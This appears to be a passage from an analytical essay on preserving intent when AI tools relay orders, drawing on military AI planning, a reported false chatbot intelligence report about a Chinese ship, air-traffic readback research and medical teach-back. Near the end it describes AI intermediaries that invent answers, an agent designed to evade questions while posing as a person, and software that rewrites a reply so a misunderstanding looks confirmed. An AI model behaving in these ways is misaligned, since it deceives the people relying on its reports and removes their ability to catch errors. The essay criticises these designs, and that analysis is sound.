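where p is 1 if the decision satisfies a preference and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight. In the example, the system would hold the review if its weight were higher than that of vendor access. But few managers could give weights for a whole project, and the right weights might change overnight. In Chen and colleagues' lists, preferences travel as ordinary sentences that code doesn't check. For a human recipient these may be the most useful part, since statements of priorities helped people adapt in the experiment by Winner and colleagues.

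Phrases such as "unless it's urgent" call for judgement that a rule can't supply. The sender can turn such a phrase into a rule by naming someone to decide, as the flood order does with the engineer. Code can then check whether she has approved the action, but not whether she understood what she was approving.

The list could still carry the parts of an intent that no rule can express, because each item includes the sender's exact words. The rule language has a rule that every decision satisfies, and an orchestrator could attach that rule to the sender's sentence about the purpose. The quotation would then reach the recipient under the same signature as the requirements. Nobody has tested whether a model or a person would use the quotation when the plan failed.

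## When AI writes for a military headquarters

A commander's staff turns what he wants into plans, briefings and orders, and software now does part of that work. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes two tools the US military recently added. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, but people still choose the targets. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff, for document-heavy planning and logistics work, which presumably includes drafting orders.

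### Announced speed and tested plans

Announcements about such tools tend to be about speed. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) repeats public reports that the Maven Smart System cut the time for turning satellite images into strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. But speed does not show that a plan or an order conveys what the commander wants.

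A comparison at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 came closer to a test. An AI system and human planners each built courses of action, the candidate plans a commander chooses from. According to War on the Rocks, the AI took less than a minute and its plans scored 97 per cent for viability, meaning whether they could work with the available fuel and forces. The human planners took about 19 minutes and their plans scored 48 per cent.

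The article qualifies this result in two ways. First, the AI system came from a single vendor, which had already standardized the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material. The minute doesn't include that work, and a headquarters at war would have to do it on reports that arrive late, contradict each other or come from an enemy trying to mislead it. Second, the trial was only a two-week sprint. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable.

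A viable plan can still depart from what the human intended. A plan to save the north road by breaching the levee could have enough diggers and fuel to be viable, and still be what the flood coordinator had forbidden. The Nellis scores cover only the step from a prepared problem to a set of options, so they don't measure whether a subordinate could have acted well on one of those plans after it failed.

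### A report about a Chinese ship

In 2026 a document that an analyst had prepared with AI reportedly came close to causing a military operation. The document circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026).

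Other outlets relayed CNN's account, including the news agency Report (2026) and Israel National News, in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

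The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

This whole account comes from sources CNN didn't name. Four described the plan to intercept the ship, two described the preparations to board it, and two described the aircraft. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official declined to comment on specific intelligence reports.

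CNN's account also changed a little as other outlets passed it on. Ynetnews, in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, attributed the details about boarding and aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express attributed the two quotations to two people instead of one. It also wrote that the analyst had given the chatbot the signals intelligence, whereas other versions have the chatbot combining the material and leave open how it got it. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described the plan to intercept the ship as a near "attack". There is no sign that models wrote any of these versions, and people can strengthen a story without them.

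The false report was a factual claim rather than a commander's intent, so the case isn't direct evidence of how well AI conveys intent. It matters here because the recipients couldn't see how the text was produced. Readers of a standard intelligence report can normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. The second use of AI made the chatbot's guess look like such a report, much as relaying had made the sweetener texts seem more credible.

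A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a familiar format can mislead. Suppose that one suspicion in ten about a ship's cargo is correct, and that analysts used to issue a firm report on 90 per cent of the correct suspicions and 1 per cent of the false ones. The share of firm reports that are right is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.91

If chatbots raise the share of false suspicions that end in a firm report from 1 to 10 per cent, the result falls to 0.50. The reports would look the same as before, so an officer who had learned to trust them would have no reason to stop.

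Human analysts also make mistakes, and nobody knows whether this one would have read the manifest correctly without a chatbot. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, CNN's sources blamed pressure to produce intelligence faster, younger analysts who trusted AI too readily, and the lack of a single standard for verifying its output. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton that supports the worry about trust. People who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

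### An exercise recording in 1979

The US military had mistaken the status of a message before. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded exercise scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and air-defence aircraft took off in response to a missile attack that did not exist. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes the episode using a US diplomatic account from the time. Built-in checks showed in less than six minutes that the warning was false. The aircraft, which carried no nuclear weapons, returned, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

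The diplomatic account may be flattering, because a government that has to explain a false nuclear alarm has good reason to stress how well its checks worked. Still, the checks did show that the attack was false, even though it had been convincing enough to launch aircraft. They must have used something other than the recording, since reading it again would only have shown the same missiles. Similarly, a second officer could have approved the grammar, format and logic of the report on the Chinese ship without learning anything about the cargo. To check the cargo, someone had to go back to the underlying intelligence.

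Recipients could rely on such a check more in 1979 than in 2026. The 1979 checks were part of the warning system, whereas in 2026 officials didn't look closely until just before the operation, and it isn't clear what prompted them to.

Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical modern version in which three AI assistants handle a fictional missile strike from an exercise. One summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The word "exercise" is lost along the way. The officer who receives the three documents sees that they agree and may mistake them for independent confirmations, although all three come from one invented event.

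That label resembles a binding condition because it determines what readers may do with every other sentence, but it is short and easy to lose. The article recommends attaching a lasting record of origin to such material and giving training software permissions that expire and don't extend to real operations. It also recommends testing the boundary by removing an exercise label or sending a simulated order towards a real system, then recording what gets through. No breach of this kind was reported in the exercises it describes, including one in which the US Army's III Armored Corps tried AI planning tools with British and Polish partners.

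### Putting intent into the software

Officers disagree about how to protect a commander's intent when software does so much of the work. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose building that intent into the software. They argue that a final human approval comes too late, because by the time an officer reviews a strike for approval, the system may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave him little to decide. If he had to approve every earlier step, the system would lose the speed that made it attractive. They therefore want commanders to set constraints and weights in advance that would shape every automated decision.

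Their article, which Breaking Defense published, describes this with mathematics from signal processing. A(f) is the system's activity, sorted by frequency f, or how quickly each part of it changes. The slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts are reactions to local events. A weighting W(f) determines how much of each part to let through. In the simplest reading, the resulting behaviour is

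S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

With a weight of 1 for slow parts and 0.5 for fast ones, the system would keep its long-term aims and respond half as strongly to local events.

This is closer to a metaphor than a design. A wish to get patients out of a hospital has no obvious frequency, and the article doesn't explain how to measure one. It uses S for the system's behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in a diagram caption. It reports no tests. The constraints are the more practical part of the proposal, since software can enforce a ban on breaching the levee without a theory of frequencies.

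But someone has to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights, which is another handoff. An engineer might do it months before the operation, for a commander he has never met, and the software would enforce any misreading, as it did with the signed lists.

The approach also handles surprises poorly. According to the caption, influence shifts from supervisory control to the system's own responses as conditions become more dynamic. The weights are supposed to keep those responses in line with the mission, but someone chose them before the surprise. Fixed weights reflect that person's conclusions but don't include the commander's reasons, which a human subordinate could have used to decide what to do.

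The ship case partly supports Annett and Giordano's argument, since the officers preparing to board were acting on a choice that an earlier machine error had created. It also counts against their argument, because a late human check stopped the operation.

### Keeping the understanding between people

Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that software can't produce shared understanding. Dashboards and AI tools improve awareness of what is happening, but shared understanding also requires people to agree on what it means and how to respond. Two headquarters can look at the same data and reach incompatible conclusions because they have different authorities, incentives and assumptions. If AI speeds up both headquarters, they will act on their disagreement sooner.

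Farnell gives the example of a crisis in which an adversary declares a three-day exclusion zone at sea near an important island chain. The US president needs options. Ships could enter the zone, show their presence outside it, or stay away while the US applies pressure elsewhere. Before anyone opens an analytical tool, he wants the commander and staff to settle questions such as what the political aims are, how much risk of escalation is acceptable and what allies should conclude from the response. A staff that begins by asking an AI system for the best course of action skips these questions. The system may then produce a technically sound plan that reflects the habits of one service, such as the navy, and the other services may misread it.

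He suggests using AI to reveal where people disagree about facts, constraints and risks, so that they can resolve the disagreement themselves.

This takes time, which commanders under pressure don't have. In a three-day crisis, a staff that spends the first day agreeing on the problem may leave its subordinates too little time to prepare. More seriously, people who have talked at length may still misunderstand each other. In Shattuck's experiment, only 34 per cent of responses matched on the strict count. Farnell's main historical evidence is how quickly the coalition dismantled Iraq's command network in January 1991. He credits shared understanding, but one successful campaign isn't enough to separate the effect of shared understanding from that of the coalition's other advantages.

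His proposal still helps in deciding what to give the software. A model given the answers to his questions has much more of the commander's intent to work from than one given a map and a request for the best plan.

### Sending less information down

Matei and Reed want AI to reduce what each person has to read. They argue that good command depends on a deliberate imbalance in which a lot of detailed information flows up from the field and short directions based on intent flow down. They cite Eppler and Mengis, who found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

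Their method has two steps. Condensation turns raw reports, images and video into structured data, such as a database that links people, places, events and equipment. Distillation turns these data into something a particular person can use, such as a warning for a platoon leader or a supply forecast for a regional headquarters. Orders would become shorter, and junior officers would have more freedom in carrying them out.

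AI writing addresses a real need. Staff officers spend hours copying material between incompatible systems, and a platoon leader under fire can't read a brigade's files. Short orders can also be good, like the spoken reply of Shattuck's brigade commander.

The software has to decide what is relevant before anyone knows what will go wrong. Matei and Reed's opening scene, set near Bakhmut in Ukraine, shows this difficulty, although they intend it as an advertisement. A captain sees one alert on a clean display. A suspected armoured column has stopped three kilometres away, and the AI suggests that it may be preparing an artillery position. He requests a strike without looking at the full feeds, and moments later "the ravine flashes white". The scene doesn't reveal what was in the ravine. If the AI was wrong, the information that could have warned the captain may have been in the material the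 system filtered out.

Matei and Reed acknowledge two dangers. Senior commanders who can see everything may be tempted to interfere in small decisions, and people may trust a usually reliable system too much. They answer that armies should integrate AI carefully and use it to support initiative at lower levels. This advice doesn't cover when the captain should open the full feeds. As War on the Rocks points out, an enemy can also exploit his trust without touching the software, by setting out decoys and false signals that the software then condenses.

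A model that condenses orders as they pass down the chain of command might also treat the purpose as background and keep only the tasks. Commanders in Klein's sample often left out the higher purpose themselves, so a model trained on existing orders would learn from many that lack it. A display that always showed the purpose and the limits in full, and condensed everything else, would avoid some of this risk but take up a few more lines.

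### What repetition is for

Military staffs communicate the same thing many times. An officer may read an order, see it drawn on a map, hear it in a briefing and discuss it with fellow officers. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) suggests that armies developed these habits to suit people. Repeating and restating ideas, communicating them in several forms and discussing them as a group help people under stress to understand the situation and trust each other enough to work towards the same goal.

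McDowell and colleagues consider these habits critical and warn that projects to introduce new technology often try to replace them. But if the habits exist because of how people think and communicate, human-machine partnerships might achieve the same unity differently. The paper illustrates this with a fictional scene in which an enemy jams a major's communications and his planning software offers new courses of action. The software predicts that nearly every other unit's software will rank one of them highly, so the units could coordinate on it with little communication. A bolder plan needs a distant battalion whose software probably won't suggest it, so another officer has to get a small amount of critical information through the jamming. The major then watches a "unity of effort meter" to see whether everyone is coordinated.

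Shared software plays the role here that shared schooling played in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Its commander, Helmuth von Moltke, selected and developed officers who could predict each other's actions without communicating. Software might achieve this faster. But units can agree with each other and all be wrong about what their commander wants. If the same model gave every unit the same wrong version of the commander's intent, the units would still score highly on a measure of unity.

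Repetition between people can catch such errors because the versions don't all go wrong together. Suppose a supervisor learns about the engineer's veto from a written order, a marked map and a spoken briefing, and that each version independently has a probability p of getting it wrong. If he believes the majority, he is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.1 this is 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single version. If he asks the coordinator whenever the versions disagree, he goes wrong only when all three contain the error, which happens once in a thousand orders (0.1³). He would have to telephone about 27 per cent of orders, and someone has to be there to answer.

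Suppose a model generates the order, the map and the briefing script from one draft. The three versions will match, but the supervisor will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time, as if he had received only one. He may also be more confident because he has seen the same thing three times. That confidence would repeat the mistake of counting three summaries of one fictional missile strike as three confirmations.

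Human versions aren't fully independent either, because staff officers copy from each other and every version begins with what the commander said. None of them can correct a purpose that he stated badly. Some differences between versions are just typing errors that waste time, and software that generates every version from one source would remove those. Repetition is worth protecting when a different person works from different knowledge. An engineer who marks the map from her own records might notice that the order allows digging where she never would. A second analyst who had to write up the findings on the Chinese ship might have asked how the first one knew what the cargo was.

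Writing an order also teaches the staff what is in it. A War on the Rocks article notes that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different task from building one from scratch. It proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and leaving largely intact the part that coordinates it and answers for it. Experienced officers would spend their time challenging what the machine wrote. That is sensible while there are experienced officers to do it, but most of them presumably learned to spot a bad plan by producing plans. The article warns that a staff may lose the ability to plan without machines, and that a smaller staff has fewer people to fall back on when it loses a section chief or its network.

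The article calls on the Pentagon to designate one headquarters to try out different staff designs. Such a trial could test whether subordinates notice a mistake that is repeated across documents. The organisers would plant a mistake in the commander's draft, for example by changing a required approval to a recommended one. In some exercises a model would generate every document from that draft, and in others separate officers would prepare the map and the briefing from the commander's spoken guidance. The organisers would count how many subordinates noticed the mistake before acting on it and measure how much longer the second method took.

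## How a recipient's understanding can be checked

Planting a mistake in an exercise draft would show how often a staff notices errors, but a coordinator who has just issued an order needs to know, before the supervisor acts, whether he has understood it. Air traffic controllers need to know the same about nearly every instruction they give, and researchers have measured how often their method of checking fails.

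### Readback

An air traffic controller gives instructions by radio, and the pilot must repeat every instruction that affects the aircraft's movement, such as a change of altitude, speed or direction. The controller must listen to this readback and correct any mistakes. Researchers call a failure to catch one a hearback error. Because no software rewrites the messages, the error rates measure human error.

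A readback doesn't have to use the same words as the instruction. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues) gives an example in which a controller tells a British Airways flight to slow to 180 knots until four miles from a radio beacon and to contact the tower on 118.7. The pilot answers, "one eighty to DME four tower one eighteen seven speed bird two thousand". This readback is correct and complete, though almost none of the phrasing matches. But a pilot who answers "heading left" to an instruction that said "heading right" has made an error, even though the two phrases share a word.

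According to the same paper, between 1 and 2 per cent of transmissions contain a readback error. The share of these errors that controllers catch depends on where they work. If 1.5 per cent of readbacks are wrong everywhere, the catch rates imply the following.

| Controller | Readback errors caught | Wrong readbacks left uncorrected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| En route (between airports) | 90% | 1.5 |
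| Tower | 63% | 5.6 |
| Approach | 50% | 7.5 |

The figures in the last column are rough because the rates come from different studies and error rates also vary by phase of flight. *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) gives a wider range of 1 to 4 per cent for readback errors and reports that 40 to 60 per cent of them go undetected, far worse than the en-route figure in the table.

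Helmke and colleagues suggest that controllers miss more errors when they handle more transmissions in a given time. If so, a flood coordinator with forty orders to issue would listen least carefully on the night when mistakes mattered most.

The literature on readback uses the same figure, about 80 per cent, for different claims about miscommunication. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a NASA survey in which miscommunication was a causal or circumstantial factor in about 80 per cent of aviation incidents and accidents. In the paper's abstract, the figure refers to readback anomalies, which are only one kind of miscommunication. Helmke and colleagues, citing safety reports, describe miscommunication as the cause of roughly 80 per cent of incidents and accidents.

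In the flood, readback would catch a wrong road. If the supervisor answers, "Keep North Street open until the hospital is evacuated", the coordinator can correct him in a few seconds. She would learn much less from a perfect repetition, because he could repeat every word without thinking about why the hospital is mentioned. Readback is also little help with the sender's own mistakes. If she names the wrong road, he'll repeat it accurately, and she may well hear the name she meant to say instead.

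### Instructions as text

Controller-pilot data link replaces some radio instructions with text on a cockpit display. It carries the controller's message without rewriting it, so it isn't an automated intermediary. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) studied ten hours of voice traffic at a centre where the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to introduce data link in 2019. They wanted a baseline, and identified the errors they expected data link to eliminate.

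| Problem | Expected effect of data link |
|---|---|
| Fast speech or an accent makes an instruction hard to follow | Removed |
| A pilot accepts an instruction meant for another aircraft | Removed, because only the addressed aircraft gets the text |
| Two people transmit at once, or something blocks a transmission (1.9% of transmissions) | Reduced, because fewer people need the radio |
| A pilot forgets the instruction | Reduced, because the text stays available |
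| A pilot sets the wrong radio frequency | Reduced where the equipment loads the frequency itself |
| A pilot misreads the text | Possible |
| A controller sends the wrong instruction, or sends it to the wrong aircraft | Still possible |

Most readback errors in the sample involved changes of radio frequency. These changes and altitude instructions together made up 46 per cent of controllers' transmissions, and data link can carry both. Text therefore suits the messages pilots most often get wrong, which are mainly short strings of digits. These are forecasts of the system's effect, made before it was in use.

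Lennertz and colleagues describe data link messages as immune to readback and hearback errors. This is true partly because the pilot acknowledges the text without reading it aloud. But a pilot who has misread an altitude can send the same acknowledgement as one who read it correctly, so the controller may not notice the mistake until the aircraft moves.

Text also doesn't correct the sender's mistakes, which may be more common than the recipient's. Lennertz and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of incident reports from Kansas City, many of which involved a loss of radio contact. According to the reports, the controller didn't give the new frequency in 22 per cent of these losses and gave a wrong one in 14 per cent, while the pilot was at fault in 13 per cent. Readback can't catch a missing instruction, because the pilot has nothing to repeat. It isn't clear how representative the reports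 are.

### Software that listens for errors

Software could help catch wrong readbacks if busy controllers miss half of them. Helmke and colleagues built a detector that transcribes both sides of the radio exchange, extracts the instructions and compares them. It found 81 per cent of the readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic en-route traffic, and 80 per cent in trials with six controllers, who invented deliberately difficult errors.

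If the software and the controller missed errors independently, an approach controller who catches 50 per cent alone would catch 90 per cent with its help:

1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9

They probably don't, because static that hides a digit from the controller may hide it from the software as well.

In the trials, 11 per cent of the alarms were false, but that figure depends on how often pilots make errors. Suppose the detector checks 100,000 real readbacks, of which 1,500 are wrong, and finds 1,200 of these. To keep the false share of its alarms at 11 per cent, it could wrongly flag only about 148 of the 98,500 correct readbacks, or roughly one in 660. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, 45 per cent of its alarms would be false. Helmke and colleagues expect controllers to start ignoring a system that interrupts them too often with false alarms.

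The trials also exposed a gap in the software. One instruction told a pilot to resume normal speed "on conversion", meaning when the aircraft switches to another way of measuring its speed, perhaps twenty minutes later. The software had no rule for "on conversion" and ignored the phrase until the Icelandic controllers used it in the trials. Until then, it would presumably have accepted a readback that left the phrase out, although a pilot who missed it might slow down twenty minutes early.

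Language models handle varied wording better, but they have a similar weakness. Deng and colleagues took real exchanges between Chinese controllers and pilots and altered correct readbacks to create errors. Their system combines a small trained classifier with a language model that is given similar examples and compares the instruction and the readback item by item. It sorted 91 per cent of 1,140 exchanges correctly, compared with 87 per cent for the classifier alone and 43 per cent for a model given only a written description of the task. In one exchange, a pilot read back heading 330 as "30" and added a digit to his flight number. The classifier marked this readback correct, but the language model detected both errors.

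They also report that the system corrects 96.6 per cent of faulty readbacks. The correction is the controller's instruction with the flight number moved to the end. It is useful on a controller's screen because it shows what the pilot should have said, but the pilot's understanding improves only when someone tells the pilot the correction.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise which errors are dangerous, using 1,000 constructed readbacks, 700 of which contained an error. Without examples or special training, the models judged between 71 and 79 per cent correctly, compared with the 70 per cent they would have scored by calling every readback wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, rated 459 of the 700 errors as less serious than they were. Giving the model rules and worked examples reduced this to 49.

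Small models that the researchers trained on the task correctly judged 93 to 95 per cent of the readbacks, but they still had trouble with conditions. "Climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but the second doesn't allow the pilot to climb until the aircraft has passed the waypoint RIVER. Chang and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat such a condition as a modifier rather than something that must come first. A model checking the flood supervisor's reply could make the same mistake with the engineer's approval.

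Their scoring method, which they used on a related task, would help with such orders. An ordinary average lets correct details make up for a serious error. They give each detail a weight for its importance and multiply, so that the score is approximately

score = 0.00001^m

where m is the share of the total weight that the model got wrong. If the flood order had five equally important parts and a reply omitted only the approval, m would be 0.2. The average would be 0.8, which looks respectable, but this score would be 0.1. On 200 outputs, it agreed better with controllers' own judgements of what was acceptable than an average with the same weights did (a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.59).

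The result depends on the weights, which come from ratings by 40 controllers and make a condition count half as much as an altitude. The coordinator would surely give the levee clause more weight than an altitude.

### Teach-back

Doctors and nurses check a patient's understanding with a method called teach-back. After explaining a treatment, the nurse asks the patient to say in his own words what he is going to do. If he gets something wrong, she explains it differently and asks again, until he gets it right. She presents this as a test of her explanation, not of the patient, which makes it easier for him to admit confusion.

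Asking a recipient to explain what he will do can reveal misunderstandings and practical problems that readback misses. A patient can repeat "twice a day with food" from memory, but if he has to explain what he'll do tomorrow, he must work out when he'll eat, and may reveal that he skips breakfast. The coordinator could similarly ask the supervisor what the road is for and when he can give it up. If the supervisor has read only the summary, which gives three priorities equal weight, he could repeat it accurately without knowing that the road matters only until the hospital is empty.

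Like the back-brief, teach-back takes place before anything has gone wrong, and it reveals only how well the recipient understands the parts the sender thinks to ask about. A patient who explains the instructions well in the consulting room may still not take the tablets.

If software has simplified or translated the instructions, the nurse has to compare the patient's answer with the original instructions, which she must know or have in front of her. Suppose a simplified leaflet has lost the warning to stop the tablets before an operation. The patient could explain the leaflet perfectly, and a nurse who checked his answer against the same leaflet would not notice that the warning was missing.

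### True or false

A sender can't talk with every member of a large headquarters, but true-or-false statements can test dozens of people at once. Thomas and colleagues used this method in Singapore, giving each person three sets of eight statements, at the start, middle and end of an exercise, with the later sets timed around meal breaks. They wrote the first set from the exercise documents and updated the later ones as the exercise went on.

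These rules for writing statements to check a recipient's understanding would suit any organisation. Half the statements should be true and half false, the language should be simple, and no statement should copy the wording of the published order. Some should cover things the commander only implied. For example, one false statement was that the commander would be pleased if the coalition force received media credit for recapturing a naval base. A recipient could not judge that statement by searching the order for matching words.

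The false statements are essential because some people agree with everything. Someone who answers "true" 24 times gets half of the answers right, but the d′ measure gives him zero. By comparison, someone who accepts 10 of the 12 true statements and 4 of the 12 false ones has a d′ of

z(0.83) − z(0.33) = 0.97 + 0.43 = 1.40

That is close to the average of the better group in Singapore.

With so few statements, the measure is crude for an individual. A person who accepts no false statements would have an infinite score, so the researchers replaced the zero with 1 per cent. Accepting one of the 12 false statements instead of none then lowers the score by 0.94 points, more than the 0.86-point difference between the two groups. The method is better at showing that a headquarters has misunderstood something than at showing that one officer has.

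In the flood example, a useful false statement would be "The crew may start digging once the engineer has a message about it." A true one would be "If the road floods, moving patients by boat serves the coordinator's purpose." The first tests the supervisor's understanding of the order's force and the second tests understanding of its purpose, and neither gives away the answer by repeating the order. The coordinator, or someone who has read her original order, has to write the statements. If a model wrote them from the summary, the supervisor could get full marks without understanding the original order.

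### Asking the intermediary

All these checks require some work from the sender or someone who knows the original order. Two proposals would instead let the recipient put questions to software.

*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) describes LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), a system meant to end the habit of using one model to expand a few points into long prose and another to condense it again. In LAAC, one model interviews the sender about what she wants to convey. A second turns the interview into a structured record, which she can review and correct. A third answers the recipient's questions from that record. In principle, this could preserve more intent than a written order, because the interview can prompt the sender for reasons and limits she would have left out.

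They tested it on five published computer science papers, with experts playing the authors, and found losses at every step:

- **Capturing what the sender said:** The record was 85 to 90 per cent accurate on the main contributions but only 60 to 70 per cent on detailed methods and statistics. An accuracy of 94.3 per cent could become "high accuracy".
- **Getting the same record twice:** They processed one interview ten times with varying amounts of randomness. A limitation that the author had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten records.
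- **Answering questions:** The model gave accurate answers to 82 per cent of the questions that the record answered directly. When the record held no answer, it invented one 31 per cent of the time.

There were only 50 questions, of which some were answered in the record, some needed an inference and some couldn't be answered from it. If a third were unanswerable, the 31 per cent rate represents about five invented answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 56 per cent. Newer models may also invent fewer answers. The tests didn't measure how many errors a real sender would have corrected when reviewing the record.

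Even so, the invented answers matter more for orders than for research papers. A supervisor who has the order will rarely ask the software which road to keep open. He'll ask whether he may breach the levee if the engineer's phone is dead, because the order doesn't tell him. Suppose four in five of his questions concern things the coordinator never discussed, and the model always responds to the rest. Inventions would then make up

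(0.8 × 0.31) / (0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2) = 0.55

or more than half of the answers he gets. An invented answer here could amount to forged permission. The supervisor would believe that the coordinator had considered his situation and decided, when in fact nobody had.

Rafi and colleagues propose linking each item in the record to the sender's own statement in the interview, and making the model detect when it has no basis for an answer. The software should also pass unanswered questions on to the sender, since only she can settle a case she didn't foresee. For the flood, a reply such as "She hasn't covered this, and I've asked her" would be slower than an invented answer but much safer.

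*Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes direct contact between the two people. Alice chats with an agent that plays Bob, and Bob chats with an agent that plays Alice. When Alice mentions that she went to the cinema yesterday, the agent playing Bob extracts this as a dated fact and sends it to the agent playing Alice, which may later mention it to Bob as if it were her.

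Aoyama and colleagues deliberately gave up accurate transmission in this design. They call the agents' changes to a message "modulation" and don't count them as errors. To calm a political dispute, for example, the agents could leave out the anger and pass on only the arguments. This may be harmless in a friendly chat between strangers, which the prototype was built for. The researchers have not yet tested the prototype with users or measured how much of a message is preserved.

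Two features of this agent would be dangerous if the message were an order. When the agent can't answer a question from the information it has, it has instructions to "give an evasive response" while speaking as the other person. This avoids outright invention but also hides that the real person hasn't been asked. The agent also responds immediately, so Alice may get a warm reply to her news before Bob has heard any of it. If the coordinator told such an agent not to breach the levee without approval, it could answer "Understood" while the supervisor was still asleep.

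In the prototype, a model checks whether the agent has mentioned each piece of information in the conversation. This would confirm that the supervisor's agent had mentioned approval, but not that the supervisor had understood it as a veto.

### When the reply returns through the same software

A reply from the real supervisor can mislead the coordinator too, if the software that changed her order also rewrites his answer. Suppose it turned "do not breach without approval" into "approval is relevant to any breach". The supervisor replies, "Approval is relevant, so I'll let the engineer know." The software shortens this to "Supervisor confirms engineer approval requirement." The coordinator sees what she expected and marks the order as confirmed. The check has made things worse, because she is now more confident that he understood her than if she had heard nothing.

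A noisy radio seldom does this. If static garbled one digit in fifty and replaced it at random with another, the chance that the return trip would change a wrong digit back to the original is

1/50 × 1/9 = 1/450

A model's changes are systematic, so if it treats "required" and "relevant" as nearly the same, it may swap them in both directions. It may also use the original order, if it still has it, to tidy up an unclear reply. The coordinator would then be reading her own words and would learn nothing about what the supervisor understood. Translation software can undermine teach-back in the same way, by mistranslating a nurse's instruction and then translating the patient's faithful restatement of the mistranslation back into the nurse's original phrase.

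Let p be the chance that the order reaches the supervisor with a changed meaning, h the chance that the coordinator notices a wrong reply when she sees one, and r the chance that the software turns the wrong reply back into the right one. The chance that an error occurs and she misses it is then

p × [r + (1 − r) × (1 − h)]

Suppose p is 0.1 and h is 0.9, the catch rate of en-route controllers. If the supervisor's words reach her unchanged, r is zero and she misses an error in 1 per cent of orders. If r is 0.6, this rises to 6.4 per cent. Better listening would help little, because even a perfect listener would miss an error in 6 per cent of orders.

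An organisation could measure r by having recipients send deliberately wrong replies and counting how many still look wrong when they reach the sender. The problem is also easy to avoid if the supervisor telephones or the software passes on his reply word for word. The coordinator can also ask to see the text he received, which would show her the word "relevant" before he replied. A second model that has never seen the order is a weaker safeguard, because it may misread the same phrase in the same way.

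### What the checks cost

Each spoken exchange uses time on a channel that other people need. In the Kansas City recordings, someone was talking 35 per cent of the time on average, and 64 per cent of the time in the busiest hour. Passing an aircraft to the next controller by voice takes four transmissions: the instruction, the readback, the pilot's call to the new controller, and that controller's acknowledgement.

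Data link can eliminate the pilot's spoken call to a new controller by telling the pilot only to monitor the new frequency. That call may seem unnecessary, but the pilot also states his altitude in it, which gives the new controller a chance to notice if he is at the wrong one.

Suppose a readback takes 15 seconds and a teach-back takes two minutes. Readbacks for all forty of the coordinator's orders would take ten minutes, which she can probably spare. Teach-backs for all of them would take 80 minutes, which she can't spare in the middle of a flood. True-or-false statements take little of the supervisors' time, but someone has to write them, so they make more sense for a standing plan that dozens of people will use than for an order that one person will carry out tonight.

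She might therefore ask for a readback of every order and keep teach-back for the few, such as cutting a levee, where a mistake can't be undone. Spending two minutes on what the approval is for would also give her a chance to mention the housing estate downstream, if that was her reason. Neither check helps when the telephone is dead and there is water in the wards. The supervisor then needs to reach someone who can decide, and the easiest way to prepare is for her to add a name and a second number to the order before she goes off shift.
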